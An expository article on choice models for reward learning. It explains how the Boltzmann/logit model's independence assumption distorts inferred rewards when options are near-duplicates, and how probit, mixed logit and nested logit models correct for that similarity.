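# Similarity-aware models of human choice for reward learning

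## How a reward is inferred from choices, and what the Boltzmann model assumes

Similarity-aware choice models are mathematical models of human choice in which similar options share probability, whereas a simpler model would count each one separately. Psychologists, economists and transport planners developed most of them, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have since adopted them for reward learning. A reward function assigns every possible outcome or course of behavior a number for how much a person wants it. Hand-written reward functions often fail to produce the behavior their designers intended, so reward learning estimates the function from human evidence, such as what people do, which of two results they prefer, and when they reach for the off switch.

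Inferring a reward from choices requires a model of how people's wants lead to their choices. The model must allow for noise, because people do not choose consistently even in the laboratory. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects failed to repeat their choice when offered the same options again. The standard model in reward learning is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. It is also called softmax, multinomial logit or the Luce-Shepard rule, and Bradley-Terry when there are only two options. The probabilities depend only on the rewards, so for given rewards they are the same whether the options are nearly identical or completely different.

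### Running a choice model backwards

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit most kinds of human feedback to robots into one scheme. A person picks an option c from a choice set C, meaning the options among which the researcher supposes the person to have chosen. For any candidate reward function r, the Boltzmann model gives that pick a probability:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

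The number β describes how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

This formula runs from rewards to choices. Inference runs the other way, through Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

The researcher starts with a prior belief P(r) over candidate rewards. After observing a choice, the researcher multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the beliefs to sum to one. Suppose there are two candidates, one in which tea is worth 1 more than coffee to a person and one in which coffee is worth 1 more than tea. With β = 1, the person chooses tea with probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second. A researcher who began at even odds therefore believes the first candidate with probability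 0.73 after seeing the person choose tea once, and 0.88 after seeing it twice.

Exact updating of this kind is often intractable when there are very many candidates, as when a neural network represents the reward. Many systems instead use maximum likelihood, which drops the prior and looks for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. With either method, the data determine only differences between rewards, since adding 5 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Choices alone also cannot distinguish a strong preference from a careful chooser, because β and the rewards appear only as a product. The arithmetic below follows the usual convention of setting β to 1 and the reward of some reference option to 0.

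Kinds of data differ mostly in their choice set, C. In a pairwise comparison, the person says which of two options is better, so C has two known members. Picking from a list gives a longer C, as in best-of-three data, which record the option a person took out of three. Demonstrations are harder because the researcher sees only what the person did. When someone guides a robot arm from a shelf to a table, the researcher sees one trajectory (a complete sequence of movements) and has to suppose that the person chose it over all the others the arm could have followed. Jeon and colleagues call this an implicit choice set and warn that a researcher who gets it wrong may infer a worse reward. The set enters the formula through the denominator, so any mistake about what is in it, or about how its members should count, affects the inferred reward directly.

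The same method applies to language models. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use it to derive the standard way of training a reward model. A labeler picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training adjusts the reward function to make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. They also give a closely related likelihood for demonstrations. One limitation they list is that this likelihood assumes complete knowledge of the available responses.

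### Two derivations of the Boltzmann model

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule from a single condition on observable behavior, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is in the choice set. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. If someone chooses tea twice as often as coffee when only those two are available, they must still choose tea twice as often as coffee when milk, juice and water are added.

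The derivation is short. Choose any option as a yardstick and let v(i) be the odds of option i against it. By IIA these odds hold in every choice set, so the ratio of P(i) to P(j) is v(i)/v(j) everywhere, and since probabilities sum to one,

P(i | C) = v(i) / Σ v(j), summing over every j in C.

If no option has probability zero, every v(i) is positive and can be written as exp(r(i)), which gives the Boltzmann model. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the robotics version of the model back through this derivation. The exponential is only a choice of scale for the reward. The substantive assumption is IIA, which can reasonably be defended as a standard of consistency. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that Luce's axiom is, in a precise sense, the probabilistic version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference,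 the textbook requirement that a person who picks x when y is available should not elsewhere pick y when x is available.

A different derivation starts from psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 proposal that each option produces a fluctuating impression and that people take whichever option makes the strongest one at the moment of choice. Models of this type, called random utility models, add a random amount to each option's reward and assume that the person takes the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the randomness has two mathematically identical interpretations. One person's tastes may vary from occasion to occasion, or a population may contain people with fixed tastes that differ from one another. Reward learning needs both interpretations, since some datasets come from a single demonstrator and others pool the judgments of many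 labelers.

Which random additions produce the Boltzmann model? The answer is independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which older papers call the double exponential or, confusingly, the Weibull. A standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose that option i's total comes to t. Each rival j then has a total below t with probability exp(−e^(r(j)−t)). Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that i beats all its rivals at once, and averaging over the values that t can take gives

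P(i) = ∫ e^(r(i)−t) · exp(−S·e^(−t)) dt = e^(r(i)) / S, where S = Σ e^(r(j)) over the whole choice set.

That is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The multiplication is the step that matters for similarity, because it is valid only if the random additions are independent, so that a person who happens to be in the mood for one option is no more likely than usual to be in the mood for another just like it.

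Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that among models with independent and identically distributed additions, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's axiom when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. He also derived the Gumbel distribution from a condition weaker than IIA. Suppose someone may take one drink from a tray that holds k identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k, and within this class of models only Gumbel additions guarantee this. The condition applies only when every drink has the same number of cups. If a tray with one cup of each drink gains a second cup of coffee, the Boltzmann model raises the total probability of coffee from one third to one half for a person who likes all three drinks equally.

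All random utility models, including Boltzmann, obey a condition looser than IIA called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. This holds because an option with the highest total in the larger set also has the highest total in any subset that contains it. Regularity allows a new option to take much of its probability from one existing option and none from another, whereas IIA requires it to reduce all the existing probabilities by the same proportion.

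### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized this proportional shrinking in 1960, a year after Luce's book. If two options are very similar and a third is quite different, a person may be indifferent between any two of them, yet choose the different one more often than either of the similar ones when offered all three. Luce's formula cannot produce that pattern, because indifference within every pair requires the three values to be equal, and the formula then gives each option a one-third chance of being chosen. Gul and colleagues note that this difficulty is known in the literature on estimating choice models as the duplicates problem.

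Its best-known form concerns commuting, and *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, credits that form to McFadden. Half of a town's commuters take the train and half take the bus. The buses are red or blue and nobody cares about the color, so the train, the red buses and the blue buses have shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Rodríguez applies the Boltzmann model to these shares in *The Conditional Logit Model*. The model can match them exactly, with a reward of ln 2 for the train and 0 for each bus. If the company then withdraws the blue buses, their passengers presumably move to the red ones, so the train and the bus each still carry half the commuters. But the fitted model predicts that the train will carry twice as many commuters as the bus. Its rewards were wrong even though they fit the original shares exactly, and the error became visible only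 when the choice set changed.

Replacing the Gumbel distribution with another does not help. McFadden gives the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color, where people choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. He shows that the same problem affects every model in which the probabilities depend only on the options' average values. Independent normal noise fails exactly as Gumbel noise does. If three options have equal rewards and independent, identically distributed noise, then by symmetry each is chosen a third of the time, whatever the shape of the noise. To predict the choices in McFadden's example, a model needs some information about which options are alike.

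The distortion can also reverse the inferred ranking of options. In a variant by Gul and colleagues, people choosing between one bus and a train pick the bus with probability 0.6. When they choose among the train and three buses of different colors, they pick each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. A Boltzmann model fit to the pairwise choices assigns every bus a higher reward than the train, by ln 1.5 (about 0.41). The same model fit to choices from the full set assigns the train a higher reward than every bus, by ln 2 (about 0.69), even though the commuters' tastes are the same in both datasets.

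### The A, B, B' example

We can compare models on equal terms using a simplified version of the bus story, in which three options have equal reward. A is distinct, while B and B' are near-duplicates that differ only in ways the chooser hardly cares about. A person who treats B and B' as one option first chooses between A and the B type, with even chances, and then picks B or B' more or less at random.

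| Choice set | Boltzmann model, equal rewards | Person who treats B and B' as one |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A, B' | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| B, B' | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A, B, B' | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The person's behavior in the last row violates IIA, since the odds of A against B go from 1:1 to 2:1 when B' is added. It does not violate regularity, because A stays at one half and B falls to one quarter. A random utility model can therefore still describe this person if the random additions to B and B' rise and fall together.

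Now suppose that a researcher collects many best-of-three choices from such people and fits the Boltzmann model. Maximum likelihood matches the predicted shares to the observed ones, so the fitted rewards satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The true difference in reward is zero, but the estimate converges on ln 2, so more data only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose 50 of 100 choices go to A and 25 to each of the other two options. If the researcher starts with equal belief in "all three are equal" and "A is better by ln 2", applying Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model gives odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the second hypothesis, which is false. The error also grows with the number of near-duplicates. With n of them instead of two, people still choose A half the time and each duplicate with probability 1/(2n), so the fitted advantage of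 A is ln n, or about 2.3 for ten duplicates.

A robot that acted on the fitted reward would always choose A, though the person has no preference, and would give up as much as 0.69 units of other reward to get it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit will attribute A's false advantage to whatever feature distinguishes A from B and B', and the robot will apply that feature's weight even in situations where neither A nor B exists.

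### Where the error hides and where it is routine

Data from pairs would not have exposed any of this. IIA requires the odds between two options to stay the same when the choice set changes, and a single pairwise comparison, however often it is repeated, involves only one choice set. Whatever share of people choose A over B, some difference in reward reproduces it exactly. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* explains, in terms of random utility, that a two-outcome logit model can never violate IIA because only the difference between the two totals matters, and any unobserved element common to both cancels.

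Comparisons among several pairs can partly test the Boltzmann model. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) cites Luce's Product Rule as the classical criterion for such data. For any three options, the rule requires the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x to have the same product as the probabilities of the three opposite choices. The A, B, B' example satisfies the rule because both products are one eighth. In this example, a researcher who collects only pairwise comparisons infers the correct rewards, all equal, and sees no sign of a problem. The problem appears when the researcher uses the same model to predict or interpret choices from a larger set. Language-model feedback is mostly pairwise, so it avoids this problem to some degree, but not when labelers pick from lists of answers.

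Demonstrations are not protected in this way, because their choice sets are enormous and full of near-duplicates. Bobu and colleagues give an example with two equally good paths to a goal, one passing to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the existing one, lowers the probability of going left to one quarter. Bobu and colleagues argue that real trajectory spaces are like this everywhere, so the example isn't contrived. Shifting any robot arm movement by a millimeter produces another movement, so the choice set is a continuum of options with every degree of similarity. The space is also bounded and uneven, so a movement that passes between two close obstacles or runs near a joint limit has few neighbors, while one through open space has many.

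In a continuous space, the sum in the Boltzmann denominator becomes an integral, and the probability of a group of equally good trajectories is proportional to the group's volume times the exponential of their shared reward. If the routes through open space occupy ten times the volume of the routes through a gap, the model predicts that a person who is indifferent between them will use the gap one time in eleven. If the person uses the gap half the time, the fitted reward will include a preference for the gap worth ln 10. The volumes depend on how the engineer parametrizes the movements or samples them for the calculation, not on what the person wants. To correct for this, Bobu and colleagues proposed LESS, a model that lowers a trajectory's probability when many others lie near it.

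Other remedies change the noise, group the options, or model the choice in terms of the features that options share. They differ in how similarity enters the model and in whether the researcher specifies it beforehand or estimates it from the data. For reward learning, it is equally important how much each remedy improves the accuracy of the inferred reward and how much additional data and computation it needs.

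## Correlated noise in Thurstone's model and the multinomial probit

The oldest way to make similar options share probability is to correlate their noise. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, published in 1927, three decades before Luce's rule, included a correlation between a judge's errors about the two things being compared. Thurstone set that correlation to zero in the simplified versions he meant for practical work, because the arithmetic was otherwise too laborious. The multinomial probit restores the correlation and allows more than two options.

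### Thurstone's law and its five cases

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He defined his scale as the one on which a judge's fluctuating impressions of a specimen follow a normal distribution, so each specimen has an average position S and a spread σ. Another of Thurstone's papers, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, gives the resulting law in full:

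S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favor of the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, and r is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations from their averages. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. Solving for the probability gives

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

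where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Thurstone described five cases, each simpler to work with than the last.

| Case | Whose judgments | Correlation r | Spreads σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, who judges each pair many times | One value for all pairs | Any |
| II | A group, in which each person judges each pair once | One value for all pairs | Any |
| III | Either | Zero | Any |
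| IV | Either | Zero | Nearly equal |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal |

In principle, every pair of specimens in Case I could have its own correlation. Thurstone saw that this would make the problem unsolvable, because each new pair would add one equation and one unknown. He assumed a single r for the whole series, so five specimens give ten equations for nine unknowns. But a single r cannot represent similarity. When the spreads are equal, a correlation common to all pairs changes every difference by the same factor, which only changes the units. Three options with equal rewards are still each chosen a third of the time.

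Thurstone gave two reasons why errors might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which makes the correlation r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a specimen that looks unusually fine makes the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and thought it safe to set r to zero for them. Neither reason concerns whether the two specimens resemble each other more than they resemble a third.

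Case V differs from the Boltzmann model only in that its noise is normal rather than Gumbel. The law reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142·x₁₂, so if 76 percent of judgments favor one specimen, it lies about one σ above the other.

### Why independent normal noise is not enough

Independent normal noise violates IIA, though only slightly. Suppose one option has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0, all with independent normal noise of variance 1. In a pair, people choose the better option over either of the others with probability 0.76, or odds of 3.2 to 1. When all three are available, they choose the best option with probability 0.63 and each of the others with probability 0.18, so the odds of choosing it over either one rise to about 3.5 to 1. Under IIA, those odds would stay at 3.2 to 1 and the probability of choosing the best option would be 0.61. Data from pairs alone might not reveal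 this small violation, since Yellott found that noise distributions other than the Gumbel reproduce Luce's axiom exactly for pairs.

A probit model can violate IIA without solving the problem of near-duplicates. The violation in this example comes from the shape of the normal curve and does not depend on which options are alike, so A still gets only one third in the A, B, B' example.

### The multinomial probit

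The multinomial probit draws the rewards of all n options together from a normal distribution N(μ, Σ), and the person chooses the option with the highest draw. The vector μ contains the average rewards, and the covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each option's noise on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of options off the diagonal. Different pairs can therefore have different correlations, which Thurstone had to rule out.

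For the A, B, B' example, let every variance be 1, let the noise in B and B' have correlation ρ, and let the noise in A be independent of both. A wins if it beats B and B' at once, meaning that the differences A − B and A − B' are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from A's noise, which appears in both, and the ρ from the noise that B and B' share. The correlation between the two differences is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. A standard result for two normal variables with mean zero gives the probability that both are positive:

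P(A) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

| ρ between B and B' | P(A) | P(B) and P(B'), each | Advantage of A in a Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the false difference in reward that a researcher would infer by fitting the Boltzmann model to choices that a probit with the given ρ had generated. The error is already 0.40 at a correlation of 0.8. P(A) also approaches one half slowly, and is still below 0.49 when ρ is 0.99, because even a small independent element in the noise gives B and B' two separate chances to win. (At ρ = 1 the two tie exactly, and the table assumes that people then pick between them at random.)

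The probit also correctly predicts what happens when an option is removed, which the Boltzmann model got wrong in the commuting example. With ρ = 0.8, removing B' shifts about three quarters of its probability to B and one quarter to A, so each ends at one half. A Boltzmann model fitted to the same three-way choices would divide the probability of B' in proportion to the existing shares, leaving A at 0.60.

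### Shared errors and shared tastes

If the data come from one person, a correlation between B and B' means that the person tends to misjudge both in the same direction. A commuter who underestimates how long buses take will overrate both the red bus and the blue bus. If the data come from many people with fixed tastes, the correlation means that people who like B more than average tend to like B' more than average.

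These interpretations predict the same probabilities for a single choice but not for two choices by the same person. Suppose someone picks B over A and must then choose between A and B', and all three have equal average reward. If the noise is momentary error, drawn afresh for each choice, the second choice is independent of the first, and the person picks B' with probability one half whatever ρ is. If the noise is lasting taste, the person picks B' with the probability that B' beats A given that B does. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability that B and B' both beat A equals the probability that A beats both, which is P(A) in the table. Dividing by the probability that B beats A, which is one half, doubles P(A), so the person picks B' with probability 0.67 at ρ = 0, 0.86 at ρ = 0.8 and 1 at ρ = 1. This probability exceeds one half even at ρ = 0 because someone who chose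 B over A probably likes A less than most people do.

So a researcher who pools many people's choices can use the correlations to predict what one of them will want next. When all the choices come from a single demonstrator, the researcher is using the correlations to correct for shared errors, and should not treat them as facts about what that person values.

### Similar options are easier to tell apart

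Correlation affects choices between two options as well. With unit variances, Thurstone's formula becomes

P(better option) = Φ( gap / √(2(1 − ρ)) ).

Anything that raises or lowers both impressions together cancels out of the difference, so a higher ρ leaves less noise to obscure the gap in reward. With a gap of 0.5, the person picks the better option with probability 0.64 if ρ = 0 and 0.87 if ρ = 0.9. A Boltzmann fit converts these probabilities into gaps of 0.57 and 1.88, though the true gap is the same. Pairwise comparisons gave the correct rewards in the A, B, B' example only because those rewards were equal, which makes the probability one half at any ρ. When rewards are unequal, a Boltzmann fit can get the gaps wrong even with pairwise data.

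*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) illustrates the effect with an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates identified it correctly 85 percent of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. No Boltzmann model fits all three results, because the even split requires equal rewards for the smaller rectangles and the other two results require unequal ones. The results also violate Luce's Product Rule, because multiplying the probabilities around the three pairs gives 0.14 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A probit model with equal variances can match all three results. If the noise is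 independent between the largest rectangle and the one with a different shape, the noise for the largest rectangle and the one with a similar shape needs a correlation of about 0.82.

A similar pattern appears in choices between gambles, although preferences, unlike judgments about rectangles, have no correct answer. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which Soltani, De Martino and Camerer tuned a safer and a riskier lottery for each of 21 students so that the student would choose them about equally often. A third lottery was slightly better than the safer one in every respect. Students chose it 95 percent of the time over the safer lottery but only 78 percent of the time over the riskier one.

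The correlated probit belongs to a larger class of models in which the probability of choosing i over j is an increasing function of the reward gap divided by a distance between the options. In the probit, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. He and Natenzon proved that pairwise probabilities fit some model in this class exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. Suppose people choose i over j with probability 0.6 and j over k with probability 0.8. Moderate transitivity requires them to choose i over k with probability above 0.6. The much stricter Boltzmann model multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 4, so the probability must be 6/7, or about 0.86.

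This class of models allows much more, but it still rules out a great deal. With five options, moderate transitivity excludes more than 94% of the orderings of the pairwise probabilities that would be possible if people only had to rank the options consistently. There is also recent evidence that distance matters. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) derives distance from the tradeoffs a choice involves. Two phone plans with almost the same monthly fee and different data charges are easy to compare, while a plan with a high fee and cheap data is harder to compare with one that has a low fee and expensive data. In the paper's experiments, which covered goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people who faced the same problem again were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the tradeoffs were hardest than when they were easiest.

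All of this assumes a fixed gap in reward. In practice, similar options also tend to have similar values, which makes them harder to rank. Natenzon (2015) points out in *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"* that the combined effect can make similar options either easier or harder to rank, so a researcher cannot tell from similarity alone whether a comparison will be reliable.

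### Covariances from shared attributes

A covariance matrix for ten options has 55 different entries, and it contains nothing about an eleventh option that nobody has yet been offered. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, connected the covariances to the attributes of the options and to differences in how much people care about those attributes. In a model of this kind, a person's reward for option i is

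r(i) = Σₖ wₖ·xᵢₖ + eᵢ,

where xᵢₖ is the amount of attribute k in option i, wₖ is the person's weight on that attribute, and eᵢ is independent noise. If the weights vary independently between people with variances τₖ², the covariance between two options i and j is Σₖ τₖ²·xᵢₖ·xⱼₖ. Options that share an attribute about which people disagree therefore have correlated rewards. An attribute that everyone values equally has τₖ² = 0 and contributes nothing, however conspicuous it is.

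In the running example, let A be a train and B and B' be buses. Suppose people's liking for trains and their liking for buses each have variance 4, and the independent noise has variance 1. Each option then has a total variance of 5, of which B and B' share 4, so their correlation is 0.8 and A's probability is 0.43. The model uses two variances instead of an unrestricted matrix, and it also applies to a green bus that the company has not yet introduced. Applying to new options is useful in reward learning, where the aim is usually to evaluate behavior that no one has demonstrated.

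Wise and Hausman compared their model with the logit model on data about how commuters traveled to central Washington, D.C. The two models gave substantially different predictions. The application had three alternatives, and they judged that four or five would be quite feasible. Probit probabilities are difficult to compute because they are integrals with no simple formula, and the dimension of the integrals grows with the number of options.

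### Mixed logit

Mixed logit uses the same idea of varying tastes but keeps Gumbel noise. Given a particular set of weights w, choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and the model averages that formula over the distribution f(w) of weights in the population:

P(i) = ∫ [ exp(w·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·xⱼ) ] f(w) dw.

Suppose half the commuters get 2 extra units of reward from any train and the other half get 2 extra units from any bus. The train lovers choose A over two buses with probability 0.79 and the bus lovers with probability 0.06, so A's overall share is 0.43, almost the same as in the probit with ρ = 0.8. With only one bus, A's share is exactly one half by symmetry. IIA holds within each group, and the population violates it only because the groups differ.

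The weights in a mixed logit can have any distribution. For example, a researcher can use a lognormal distribution for sensitivity to price to ensure that nobody prefers to pay more, which a normal distribution would not do. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, with suitable variables and a suitable distribution of weights, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. To calculate the probability of several choices by one person, the model multiplies their Boltzmann probabilities for a given w and averages the product over w, which lets earlier choices inform predictions of later ones.

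Mixed logit helps less with data from a single demonstrator. If w is fixed for each person, each person obeys IIA, and someone who is indifferent between the train and the buses still has a one-third chance of taking the train when there are two buses. To correct this, the researcher must assume that the person's weights change between occasions.

### Correlation as ease of comparison

The Bayesian probit model, from Natenzon (2019), *Random Choice and Learning*, treats a person's impressions as imperfect evidence about what the options are worth. The chooser starts with the same normal prior for every option's value, receives one noisy signal per option, and picks the option with the highest expected value given all the signals, rather than simply the one with the strongest signal. The noise in the signals can be correlated, and a high correlation between two options means that the chooser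 can compare them easily. With two options, the choice probability has the same form as before. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, writes the probability of choosing i over j as Φ(√(p/2)·(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(1 − σᵢⱼ)), where p is the precision of the signals and σᵢⱼ is their correlation.

Natenzon applied the model to an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, who played recorded male calls to female túngara frogs. The females chose one call, the target, over a competitor 37 percent of the time. When the experimenters added an inferior decoy call that resembled the target, the target's share rose to 55 percent. This increase violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce it, including the multinomial probit with any Σ.

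In the Bayesian explanation, a frog should consider all six rankings of three calls equally likely before hearing anything. Suppose it can then reliably tell only that the target is better than the decoy. Three rankings remain, and the target comes first in two of them, so the target is the sensible choice unless there is strong evidence for the competitor. The fitted correlation was 0.95 between target and decoy and zero between competitor and decoy.

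Natenzon calculated that the Bayesian probit made the frogs' choices about 360 times as probable as the best random utility model did. But the Bayesian probit has seven parameters and the experiment produced only six independent proportions, so its better fit is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. In a separate test, Natenzon fitted the model without the data from one condition, in which the frogs could hear the decoy but not reach it. The Bayesian probit predicted that 61 percent would choose the target in that condition, exactly the observed share, while the best random utility model predicted 42 percent. But the omitted condition was very similar to one used to fit the model.

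For near-duplicates, the effect of correlation now depends on how precise the chooser's signals are. In the A, B, B' example with equal values and a correlation of 0.8 between the signals for B and B', very precise signals give A a probability of 0.43, as in the ordinary probit. When the signals are very imprecise, A's probability falls to about 0.20, because the chooser can still tell which of B and B' looks better but learns little about A. This result depends on the chooser expecting the values of B and B' to be unrelated before seeing the signals. That assumption fits a frog choosing among unfamiliar males better than a commuter who already knows that the color of a bus makes no difference.

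### Use on AI preference data

Preference learning for language models mostly uses the Boltzmann model and so assumes independent noise. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, argue that this amounts to assuming one underlying reward function for all users. Even after a user's choices show a taste for blunt answers, the model's estimate for a blunt answer that user has not seen is still the population average. They instead fit the multinomial probit N(μ, Σ) with correlations between items, and report that it predicted individual preferences better on several real datasets. Pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine μ and Σ, and by their account nobody had previously proved which kinds of data are.

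Normally distributed noise captures similarity only if it is correlated across responses. Case III of Thurstone's 1927 law gives each response its own mean and variance but no correlations, so two paraphrases of one answer get separate chances of winning, just as two unrelated answers would. Including the correlations makes the covariance matrix Σ very large in language-model training, where each item is a pair of a prompt and a response. An unrestricted Σ for 1,000 such items has about half a million distinct entries.

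## Grouping similar options with nested logit

If a researcher can sort the options into groups, nested logit needs far fewer parameters than a full covariance matrix contains, and the choice probabilities again have simple formulas. The model splits each decision into two Boltzmann choices, one between groups, which economists usually call nests, and one between the options inside the chosen group. For example, a commuter first chooses between train and bus, and then between the red bus and the blue one. Ben-Akiva's MIT doctoral thesis, *Structure of passenger travel demand models* (1973), introduced the model for travel. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) applied it to housing, with communities as the groups and dwellings as the options.

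### The two probabilities and the value of a group

Once a person has settled on group k, the probability of choosing option i from it is

P(i | k) = exp(r(i)/λₖ) / Σ exp(r(j)/λₖ), summing over every j in group k.

The dissimilarity parameter λₖ says how far the members of the group count as separate options (λₖ = 1) or as a single one (λₖ near 0). To choose between groups, the person needs a value for each group as a whole. That value is

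W(k) = λₖ · ln Σ exp(r(j)/λₖ), again summing over group k,

and the probability of choosing the group is P(k) = exp(W(k)) / Σ exp(W(l)), with the sum running over all groups. Multiplying P(k) by P(i | k) gives the overall probability of option i.

W(k) is called the log-sum value of the group, and apart from a constant it equals the expected reward of whichever member turns out best. If a group has n members with the same reward r, its value is r + λ·ln n, where the second term is the person's gain from having several options. For ten equally good options, that gain is 2.3 at λ = 1, 1.15 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 0. McFadden describes a study of neighborhood choice in Washington, D.C., in which Steven Lerman used this term, giving each census tract a bonus of λ times the logarithm of the number of dwellings in it.

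In random utility terms, each option's noise has a part shared with the rest of its group and a part of its own. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet, 2020) gives a formula for the covariances, which implies that two options in the same group have a noise correlation of 1 − λ², or 0.75 at λ = 0.5. Options in different groups have a correlation of zero. Nested logit and the probit give similar answers for similar correlations. If B and B' have a correlation of 0.8, the probability of choosing A is 0.42 under nested logit and 0.43 under the probit.

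### Nested logit in the A, B, B' example

Put A in a group by itself and B and B' together in another, and set all three rewards to 0. The value of A's group is 0 and the value of the other is λ·ln 2, so

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

B and B' divide the remainder equally. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices infers the gap between A and B from the ratio of their shares:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A)/P(B) ) = ln( 2 / 2^λ ) = (1 − λ)·ln 2.

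| λ | P(A) | P(B) and P(B'), each | False advantage of A in a Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

With n near-duplicates instead of two, the false advantage is (1 − λ)·ln n.

The Boltzmann fit also has a second error, but only when B and B' have different rewards. The nested logit formula divides rewards within a group by λ, so when λ = 0.5, a true gap of 0.5 between B and B' affects choices as if it were 1.0. A Boltzmann model fitted to comparisons between B and B' would therefore estimate the gap as 1.0. Fitted to comparisons of each with A, it would estimate the correct gap of 0.5, because the division by λ cancels when a group has only one available member. As in the probit, similar options are easier to tell apart. As λ approaches 0, the person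 almost always chooses the better of two grouped options, however small the difference. The limiting shares in the table hold only because B and B' have exactly equal rewards.

Correcting these mistakes requires an estimate of λ, but a single choice set of three options is not enough to estimate it. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, notes on its blog that the extra parameter of nested logit is not identified when there are only three possible outcomes. In the running example, best-of-three data yield two independent shares, but there are three parameters to estimate, two reward gaps and λ. Equal rewards with λ = 0.5 and a reward advantage of 0.35 for A with λ = 1 both fit shares of 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29 perfectly. A researcher can separate the two explanations by also offering A and B without B'. Choices would split evenly under the first explanation, while 59 percent would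 go to A under the second.

### Values of λ above 1

McFadden proved that nested logit is a random utility model if every λ lies between 0 and 1. If a λ is above 1, the model can violate regularity. Suppose B and B' share a group with λ = 3, A and B both have a reward of 0, and B' has a reward of −3.6. Adding B' to the choice set raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.53 and lowers that of A from 0.50 to 0.31, because B' makes the group more attractive without taking much from B.

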